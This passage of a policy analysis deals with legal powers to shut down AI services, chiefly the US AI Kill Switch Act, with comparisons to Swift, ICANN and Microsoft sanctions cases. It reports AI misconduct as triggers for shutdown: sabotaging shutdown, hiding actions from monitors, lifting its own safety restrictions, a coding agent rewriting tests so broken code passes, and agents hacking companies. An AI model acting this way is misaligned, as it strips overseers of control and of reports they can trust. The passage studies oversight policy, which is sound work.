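OpenAI continued serving users in France and Austria while ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, which allowed Kreitmeir and Raschky to use them for comparison. The ban also left OpenAI with a model already trained on Italians' data. OpenAI made changes to get its Italian users back, but the Garante required most of the new tools only for people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could decide whether to offer them to anyone else.

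A government can do more if the developer is within its jurisdiction, as Anthropic was within that of the United States in June 2026. A South Korean agency could similarly use Article 60 to ask a Korean developer to shut down a model that it hosts for customers abroad. If the agency made the same request to a company with no staff or assets in South Korea, compliance would depend largely on the company's goodwill. If the company refused, officials would have to block its service in South Korea instead.

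Several countries could close their markets to an AI service at once. The Korean commission planned to use the Global Privacy Assembly, which brings together 148 organisations from 95 countries, to strengthen cooperation among the regulators dealing with DeepSeek, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended*. Joint action would put much more commercial pressure on a provider than Italy could alone. But each regulator would need grounds under its own law, and the service would stay available in countries whose authorities had not joined.

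## The AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown proposals

American law has no procedure written for stopping a running AI model, which is partly why the government used export law against Anthropic in June 2026. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict a model or shut it down. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

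The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January, when every unpassed bill lapses. If the bill lapses, he can reintroduce it from a stronger position, because Democrats will control the new House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there.

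### Which companies and which incidents

The text Lieu's office published, dated ten days before the bill's introduction, sets two thresholds. Developing the model must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the model to others, through an API or a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

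The revenue threshold may leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If officials applied the test to each model separately, they could not have acted against Fable before January 2027. They might instead count a company's income from all its large models, but that would still leave out a developer that earns little because it gives its weights away. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter.

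Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the rules, CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. The rules would be due within 90 days, but CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so companies could face the requirement three months before they see the guidance.

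The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
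- The system escapes control, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by lifting its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its weights without permission.

Unintended damage must be very serious to count as a covered incident, but an escape from control counts even if it causes no damage. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent instead rewrites the test so that the broken program passes. The agent has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. Read literally, the bill would require the company to report this within 15 days and would allow the Secretary to issue an order. The order must be proportionate, which would rule out a shutdown. But companies would either flood CISA with reports or decide for themselves which incidents to leave out.

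The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and for good reason. A company that risked a shutdown order whenever a test went badly would have an incentive to test less. But tests supply much of the evidence that models resist control. In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute supports the bill by citing controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight. Such cases are rare outside tests, and Perez found only two among 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept bringing up one political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

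The bill might not have applied to either of the two emergencies of summer 2026 that its sponsors say it answers. The bypass of Fable's safeguards in June had caused no known harm. The Hugging Face intrusion in July began during a test, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the agents used a model OpenAI had not released. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that they also used a released one, so OpenAI might still have been covered. The government could then argue that the test ended when the agents left it, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's lawyers would rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle this by limiting the testing exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

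### An order from the first report to the appeal

If the bill were law and a company discovered on Monday 22 May 2028 that its model had been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring software, the company would have until 6 June to report this. Perez notes that California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires disclosure to an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The federal bill has no such deadline for urgent cases, so CISA could learn of an incident after the authority notified under California's law.

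The company reports on Friday 2 June. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that a covered incident has occurred, and at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 June orders the company to stop all inference.

| Date | Step | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 June, 9 a.m. | The Secretary issues the order | It takes effect |
| Wednesday 7 June, 9 a.m. | Last moment to petition the Secretary for reconsideration | It stays in force |
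| Monday 12 June | The Secretary's decision is due, if the company petitioned on 7 June | It stays in force unless the Secretary agrees to change it; silence counts as refusal |
| Friday 4 August | Last day to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit | It stays in force unless the court suspends it |

As soon as practicable, the company has to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. It also has to notify operators and users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. CISA then has to verify this through an audit, an inspection or the telemetry. Perez found no other American shutdown proposal that requires a company to preserve weights and telemetry. In the example, investigators could use this evidence to study how the model had hidden its actions, but the bill does not specify how long the company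 must keep it.

The company thinks that disabling one tool would have been enough, and it has two days to petition the Secretary on that ground. If the Secretary does not reply within five days, the petition fails without explanation. The company could instead go straight to the D.C. Circuit, which might be wiser because that court usually treats an agency's decision as unfinished while the agency is reconsidering it. A petition could therefore delay the lawsuit by up to a week.

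The company has 60 days to file, and the judges have no deadline for ruling. They could suspend the order in the meantime if the company showed that it would probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. But they would also weigh the public interest, and courts tend to defer to the government on national security.

A company that ignored the order would risk a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The maximum for breaches of other duties under the bill is $2 million. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model could pay the larger penalty every day and still have revenue left over. The Secretary's stronger option is to refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a judge to order compliance. A company that defied the judge's order would be in contempt of court.

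### No expiry date and no way back

Nothing in the bill ends an order once the Secretary has issued it. The order has no time limit, and nobody has to renew it. The Secretary must send Congress a report on the incident and the measures ordered, but the bill sets no deadline. If the company retrains its model so that it no longer hides anything, no official has to test the new version, and no rule sets out what the company would have to prove.

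Aviation law shows how a regulator can end an open-ended suspension. After two fatal crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 with an emergency order that also had no end date. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrective action each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez points out that the 737 MAX, like the Boeing 787 in 2013, could return to service without waiting for the accident investigation to finish. A safety agency can therefore lift a suspension once it has proof that the danger is gone, even if it does not yet have a full account of what went wrong.

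California's unsuccessful PAUSE Act, a 2026 bill on companion chatbots, contained a restart procedure. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to pause the chatbot until a human moderator reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the operator, which was a weakness, but the bill made clear who could end the pause.

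The bill also does not require the Secretary to consider the harm a shutdown could do to the model's users, such as a hospital that suddenly loses access. The Secretary's measure must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which compares the order with the danger the model poses. CISA must consider critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but not when it advises on a particular order. The hospital receives notice if practicable, and cannot petition for reconsideration.

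Congress could fill these gaps fairly easily. It could make each order lapse after 30 days unless the Secretary renewed it and gave reasons. It could also require the Secretary, within a week, to set written conditions for lifting the order, like those Italy's regulator set for ChatGPT.

### When the government may act before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law, which ordinarily means the owner gets a hearing first. The Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it held that city inspectors could seize poultry they considered rotten without a prior hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards.

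*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer precedent. Congress had let federal inspectors halt a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Supreme Court upheld this power because the statute gave inspectors specific criteria and gave mine owners a quick review. Officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the owner could then go to court. The statute also ended an order after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing near the mine. Lieu's bill has the same five-day period, but it counts a failure to respond as an answer, requires no hearing on the shutdown and sets no expiry date.

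Two other cases suggest how prompt the later hearing must be. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The Court accepted a suspension before a hearing but found a violation because the state did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank president. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so an independent body had found good reason to suspect him, whereas a shutdown order under the bill would rest on the Secretary's judgement alone.

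The power to shut down a dangerous model before hearing objections would therefore probably survive a court challenge. An order that kept a model offline for months while a petition against it went unanswered would be much harder to defend. The D.C. Circuit could make the procedure defensible by hearing urgent cases within days, but the bill does not require it to.

An order must also fit the evidence about the particular model. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. As Perez recounts, the department then withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt. An AI company that defeated one shutdown order might face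 a second one the next day.

### Is stopping a model a restraint on speech?

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that block speech before anyone hears it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claims about national security. An order to stop all of a chatbot's answers could look like a prior restraint if those answers are protected speech, but that question is unsettled. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

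The answer may depend more on the reason for the order. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed New York to close a bookshop used for prostitution. The closure prevented the sale of books, but the state was acting against conduct unrelated to them. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American users. It upheld the law because Congress was concerned about the collection of Americans' data, which was unrelated to the content of the videos. An order to stop an agent that was breaking into other companies' servers would have a similar justification.

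A much harder case would be one like Grok's in 2025, when the chatbot kept returning to one political subject and was arguably pursuing a goal its operators did not intend. Under the bill's broad definition, the Secretary could treat that as a loss of control and order the company to suspend the chatbot. A member of the president's cabinet would be switching off a widely used service because of its political statements. Courts would probably strike down such an order, but the chatbot might be offline until they did. Congress could prevent this by requiring that a loss of control involve some physical, financial or security danger.

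### The sponsors and their critics

Lieu and Moran argue that no current law requires developers to be able to stop their models, and that the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly" in June. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) cites Rozenshtein's article on the June order for a similar complaint, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, thinks it would also help the industry because customers will trust models with more important work if someone can stop them. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu stresses that models whose developers keep the weights private are already hacking other companies.

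Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill is reasonably clear about who would give the order. It names one official, the agency through which that official must act, and two others to consult.

The objection about what an order shuts off is stronger. The bill lists four capabilities but does not define "shut down". The term could cover only the model in question, or also earlier versions and the copies that customers have adapted. Perez adds that the bill does not cover the servers, chips or power supply, or specify the sequence in which a company should apply its measures. An agent's scheduled payments could therefore go through after its model had stopped.

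Klaassen and Frazier's doubts about when a shutdown is justified are the most serious. The bill treats any unintended goal as a loss of control, which is too broad, but it also makes the Secretary wait until an incident "has occurred", which is too narrow. If CISA learned that a model was about to gain control of a power station, it could prepare an order, but the Secretary could not sign it until the model had done something that counted as an incident. South Korea's emergency shutdown power requires only that harm be imminent.

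Other critics worry that the switch itself is dangerous. A CyberScoop opinion article compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that would have let American agencies listen in on private calls. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Lieu's bill leaves the controls with the company and gives the government only the right to issue orders. But hackers could still attack the company's controls. At a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, investigators found malware written to reprogram the plant's emergency shutdown equipment. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes this fear much further. Requiring independent tests of the shutdown controls would be a sensible response, but the bill does not expressly do so.

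CyberScoop's article also argues that Congress is moving too early, because the government's AI testing centre has not finished its security standards for agents. It proposes mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead. Those measures would make emergencies rarer, but would not establish how to respond to one.

Even if Congress passed the bill, officials could still use export law, which Congress has largely exempted from ordinary judicial review. An administration that could not show a covered incident might do so again, as it did in June. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the bill's procedure the only one for safety emergencies involving hosted models.

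### California, Anthropic and Amodei

The other American proposals differ mainly in who may order a stop, and how early.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | In committee |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | The developer | Conditions the developer sets in advance | Vetoed |
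| California's November recommendations | State officials | An emergency | Not yet law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Under revision |
| Amodei's November plan | The government | Training that is too risky | A proposal only |

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar shutdown capability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes his complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, regardless of their use or risk.

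Two years later, on 18 September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill, including the kill switch, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reports that the order also directed the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up its work on recent AI oversight laws.

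The recommendations that followed on 18 November go beyond SB 1047. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) lists independent testing throughout a model's development, a state power to order an immediate shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 would have left the shutdown decision to the developer, whereas the new plan would let state officials shut down systems "they deem dangerous", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That trigger is very loose, and legislators would need to tighten it. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to pursue the plan.

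California's power would reach far beyond the state, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. But Congress could override it. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

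Anthropic's draft bill gives the most protection to the company under suspicion. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the government could block a model under the draft only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

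A court requirement does not have to be slow, because American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. A judge also has less reason than a cabinet secretary to retaliate against a political opponent. The high standard of proof is a bigger difficulty. The government would need strong evidence about a model whose inner workings only the developer knows well, and a merely serious danger would not be enough. A court could instead approve a short suspension on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it.

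Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to intervene earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, the adviser who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it was supposed to control.

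Blocking a training run disrupts far fewer people than stopping a model that hospitals already use. But it doesn't affect models in service, so Amodei's plan would complement an emergency power, not replace it. The plan's most useful contribution to that power might be the evaluators. If they had been working inside the company in the example, CISA could have learned about the hidden actions on 22 May.

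### Foreign users, foreign developers and the British refusal

If an American shutdown order made a company stop inference on a hosted model, users abroad would lose access at the same time as users in the United States. The Secretary could instead order the company to suspend only certain accounts, and the bill does not rule out choosing foreign ones. But the Secretary could use this power only after a covered incident. Another country's refusal to admit AI inspectors would not qualify, so the Secretary could not respond by using the power to put pressure on its government.

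Foreign users would have even less protection than American ones. The Supreme Court held in 2020, in a case about aid groups, that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. The bill would give foreign users at most a notice, and only the company could ask for review. The Secretary would not have to consult or warn allied governments, even if their health and power services depended on the model. Lieu could add such a duty without slowing an urgent order, since a warning can go out at the same time.

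The British government rejected calls for its own kill switch in September 2026. The headline of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), which continues "created in the US", states the objection. A British switch would not stop a dangerous system running in an American data centre or prevent developers there from building more. This is a good argument against relying on a national switch for protection from superintelligence, but it is less persuasive against a more modest power to suspend AI services within Britain, where a faulty medical model could harm patients wherever its servers were. Without that power, Britain would have to ask Washington to stop a faulty American model, as it had to ask in June for access to Anthropic's.

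The United States has a similar problem with foreign developers. The bill's definition of a covered company is not limited to American firms, and CISA could investigate abroad where the applicable law allowed it. A foreign developer with American offices and customers would probably comply. If an American cloud company sold access to a foreign model and earned enough from it, the Secretary could also order that company to stop. But the order would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, and the bill does not authorise the Secretary to make American networks block a foreign service. A developer with no business in the United States could ignore an order, and the government would have to use sanctions or export controls.

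## Disconnecting banks, domains and accounts from shared networks

A government can forbid its own companies to serve a foreign bank, even though it cannot give that bank orders. The European Union used this power to disconnect Iranian banks from the main network for international payment messages in 2012, and Russian banks in 2022. These disconnections are the best available evidence of what an interoperability cutoff achieves when it is used to pressure another state.

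### How a payment crosses a border

Banks make international payments by sending each other instructions and then adjusting the accounts they hold with one another. Most instructions travel through Swift, a Belgian cooperative that connects more than 11,000 banks and other organisations in over 200 countries and territories. Swift carries only the messages, and other institutions clear and settle the payments, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Financial Messaging Systems* explains.

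In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, a buyer in Azerbaijan pays an exporter in Belarus in dollars. Each firm's bank keeps a dollar account with a large American bank, called its correspondent. JPMorgan deducts the payment from the Azerbaijani bank's account, Citibank credits the Belarusian bank's account, and the two American banks settle with each other at the US Federal Reserve.

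A government can break this chain in two places. If the United States sanctions the Belarusian bank, Citibank will probably close the bank's account. If the EU orders Swift to disconnect the bank, the account may stay open, but the bank loses its normal way of sending instructions about it. It could still send them over a secure fax line or a rival network, though much more slowly.

### Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2022

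The Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) prohibited companies from supplying "specialised financial messaging services" to Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. The aim was to make Iran stop its nuclear programme. Swift (2012) announced the same day, 15 March, that the Belgian Treasury had confirmed the ban applied to companies like it. Two days later, Swift cut off about 30 banks. Its chief executive called the disconnection "extraordinary and unprecedented", according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012).

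Swift describes itself as neutral, with no authority to decide on sanctions. It obeys EU law because it is a Belgian company, so a single EU decision can cut a bank off from its partners worldwide.

Reconnection depended on Iran's conduct, and the banks could do nothing themselves to earn it. In January 2016 international inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the steps it promised in the 2015 nuclear deal. The EU then removed many of the banks from its sanctions list, and Swift reconnected them. This is a useful model for an AI treaty because an outside body checked the facts and a consequence known in advance followed.

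In November 2018, after the United States had left the nuclear deal, Swift again suspended some Iranian banks, although no EU law required it to. Swift called the step "regrettable" and cited the stability of the financial system. Euromoney's *Banking* reports that most observers thought Swift was doing what Washington wanted. Swift answers to EU law, but it evidently cannot ignore the United States, because many of its members trade in dollars.

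After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered seven Russian banks disconnected from SWIFT starting 12 March. It left out Sberbank, which held about a third of Russian banking assets, because European countries needed a way to pay for Russian energy. The EU disconnected Sberbank and two other banks on 14 June, and extended the measures again in 2025. The delay shows how much a government's dependence on its target can limit a cutoff.

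### Payments stopped, but trade found other routes

*The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) uses records from the main system for settling large euro payments to compare Russian banks under sanctions with other Russian banks, before and after each measure. Disconnection from Swift cut a bank's euro payments by about 99.9 percent in both directions. Payments had already fallen by about 99 percent between the announcement and the day the ban took effect, so most of the drop came from the banks' partners cutting back before Swift disconnected anyone.

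Trade fell much less, presumably because a Russian importer could move to another bank or pay in another currency. In *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, Jiao and Wei estimated the effects from records of individual Russian trade transactions.

| Event in 2022 | Russian imports from the West | Russian exports to the West |
|---|---|---|
| First Swift disconnections | Down 24.2% | Down 18.9% |
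| Second Swift disconnections | Down a further 36.7% | Down a further 17.3% |
| Western banks leave Russia | Down 48.8% | Down 22.5% |

The departure of Western banks from Russia had the largest effect, although their governments had generally not required them to leave. Some feared for their reputations or came under pressure from shareholders and customers. An order to isolate an AI developer might likewise have less effect than firms' own decisions to stop dealing with the developer.

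Countries that had not joined the sanctions kept trading with Russia. American exports there fell by 53 percent after the first disconnections, but Chinese exports fell by less than 5 percent. Jiao and Wei found that Russian firms increasingly traded in other currencies, particularly the Chinese renminbi, which weakened the sanctions. They found no significant role for barter.

Russia also had its own messaging system, but it was a poor replacement for Swift. The year before the invasion, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported that the system worked only during weekday office hours, limited messages to 20 kilobytes and had attracted few foreign members.

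Some of Russia's earlier attempts to protect itself had made it more dependent on Europe. *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025) studies the milder sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. By 2021 the dollar's share of international banks' claims on Russia had fallen from 65 to 25 percent, while the euro's share had risen from 20 to 45 percent. The euro gave Russia little protection when the EU became the main enforcer of sanctions a year later.

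*Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) examined sanctions from 2021 to 2025 and found that targeted banks often kept some access to dollars and euros through longer and more fragile chains of intermediaries. In countries where sanctions had grown sharply, unsanctioned banks also lost Western partners, probably because those partners wanted to avoid any risk.

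Iran's experience suggests that such leaks help the well connected most. About $9 billion of Iranian funds passed through American accounts in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks*. Yet the Washington Institute describes Iran struggling to pay for Russian wheat, which American sanctions do not cover. A legal exemption for food or medicine does little if no bank will handle the payment. An exemption for hospitals in an AI cutoff could fail in the same way if providers found it safer to refuse the whole country.

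It is much harder to establish whether disconnection changes a government's behaviour. Russia kept fighting after some of its banks were disconnected. Mark Dubowitz, who had lobbied for a hard line on Iran, said in remarks reproduced by Pundicity that Iranian negotiators regularly asked for the Swift ban to be lifted first. This suggests that the ban gave Western negotiators something valuable to trade, but Iran was also under an oil embargo at the time, so nobody can credit the nuclear deal to the Swift ban alone.

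### Why ICANN refused to disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, to request a much broader cutoff. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*, he asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, have the web certificates issued within them revoked, and shut down root servers in Russia. Fedorov argued that Russian propaganda sites had made atrocities possible.

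Root servers hold the internet's top-level directory, which includes an entry showing which servers hold the records for addresses ending in .ru. Without that entry, those addresses would gradually have stopped working everywhere. Silicon UK put the number of affected domains at about five million. They would have included the sites of schools, shops and opponents of the war, while a propaganda outlet could have moved to a .com address.

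ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused within days, replying that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its mission did not extend to punishing anyone or restricting access to parts of the internet. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*, the organisation existed to make the internet work, not to use its coordinating role to stop it. The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine's demand* reports that Marby also told Fedorov that no single actor could shut the internet down.

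Swift claims neutrality in almost the same way as ICANN, but it disconnected the Russian banks two weeks later because an EU law required it to. ICANN had received only a request from Fedorov. The United States was best placed to compel ICANN, which is a Californian corporation, but did not try. Even an American order might have failed, because independent organisations, some of them outside the United States, run the root servers.

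ICANN was probably right to refuse Ukraine's 2022 request to revoke Russia's top-level domains. Revoking them would have given Russia and other governments a strong reason to build their own domain directories, and a divided internet would be much harder to repair than a deleted entry. But ICANN's refusal is weak evidence that the operator of an AI network could stay neutral, because the operator would also need a home government willing not to interfere.

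### Two disputes over Microsoft accounts

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to him. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) warned that Microsoft, one of the court's main technology suppliers, risked severe penalties if it continued working with the court.

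Three months later, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cites court staff as the source and adds that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

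Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further in February 2026, when he told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft then apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*, which summarises an article in The Register.

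The correction makes the court staff's account more credible. Smith's statement may still be literally true, since a company can close one person's account and go on serving the institution. By the end of October 2025, the court was giving up Microsoft's software, as the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) describes.

The MPs worried that Britain could be cut off next. Milward replied that Microsoft was prepared to defend government customers in American courts and that it offered a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time. These measures might delay a cutoff, but Microsoft would still have to obey a final order from the US government.

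Microsoft, an American company, applied European sanctions to an Indian customer, Nayara Energy. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of it, and Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days. Nayara complained that it had lost access to "its own data, proprietary tools, and products", although it had paid for the licences (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). Employees lost the use of their Outlook and Teams accounts, among other services, and Nayara turned to the Indian provider Rediff for email (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*).

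Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension and that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the EU's rules. Microsoft cited the sanctions but offered little public explanation and did not answer questions from WorldECR (2025). The Delhi High Court notified Microsoft of Nayara's petition on 28 July. Two days later, before the hearing, Microsoft restored the services. Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so the court never decided whether the suspension was lawful.

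The EU's sanctions were still in force when Microsoft changed course, so either the suspension had gone further than EU law required or Microsoft had found a lawful way to serve Nayara. Companies have good reason to read sanctions broadly, because they risk a fine if they violate them and usually only an angry customer if they overcomply. The Indian court changed that balance of risks for Microsoft within two days.

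The suspension did less damage than Nayara's complaint implied. The refinery cut production, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara later reported no disruption to its business, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. A longer suspension could have been more serious for the public because Nayara has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global.

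### What international law allows

The UN Security Council has the broadest power to order a cutoff, because Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it require member states to interrupt economic relations and communications, completely or in part. It must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but it does not have to find that anyone broke the law. But the Council did not order either of the Swift disconnections, and Russia could have vetoed the second.

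States can also interrupt communications without the Council's authorization. The constitution of the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, lets each member cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Under Article 35, a member may suspend international telecommunication services altogether, or only for certain countries or kinds of traffic. It must immediately notify all other members through the ITU's Secretary-General.

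These clauses give users almost no protection. Article 35 sets no time limit and does not require the state to give a reason, and Article 36 frees member states from any responsibility to users, including for damages. Article 40 does require services to give absolute priority to messages concerning safety of life. The treaty defines telecommunication to include any transmission of writing, images or signals, so a state could rely on these clauses to block its own residents' traffic to a foreign chatbot. The clauses do not let a state order a provider abroad to stop answering.

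If no treaty obliges country A to let its companies serve country B, cutting off those services to put pressure on B is unfriendly but lawful. If A has promised access, for instance in a trade agreement, it can justify breaking that promise only as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in 2001 in articles that are not themselves a treaty.

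Suppose again that B has refused entry to the inspectors it agreed to admit, and A wants to cut off the model that B's hospitals use to calculate doses. B must actually have broken an obligation, and A must be an injured state. If B owes the inspections to every member of the treaty, A is injured if the refusal specially affects A or radically changes the position of all the other members. Refusing inspections under an AI treaty would probably meet the second test if each member limited its own AI development only because the others did.

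A must then call on B to admit the inspectors. A must also announce its decision and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently to preserve its rights. A can use the cutoff only to make B comply, not to punish B, and must end it once B has complied and repaired any damage B caused.

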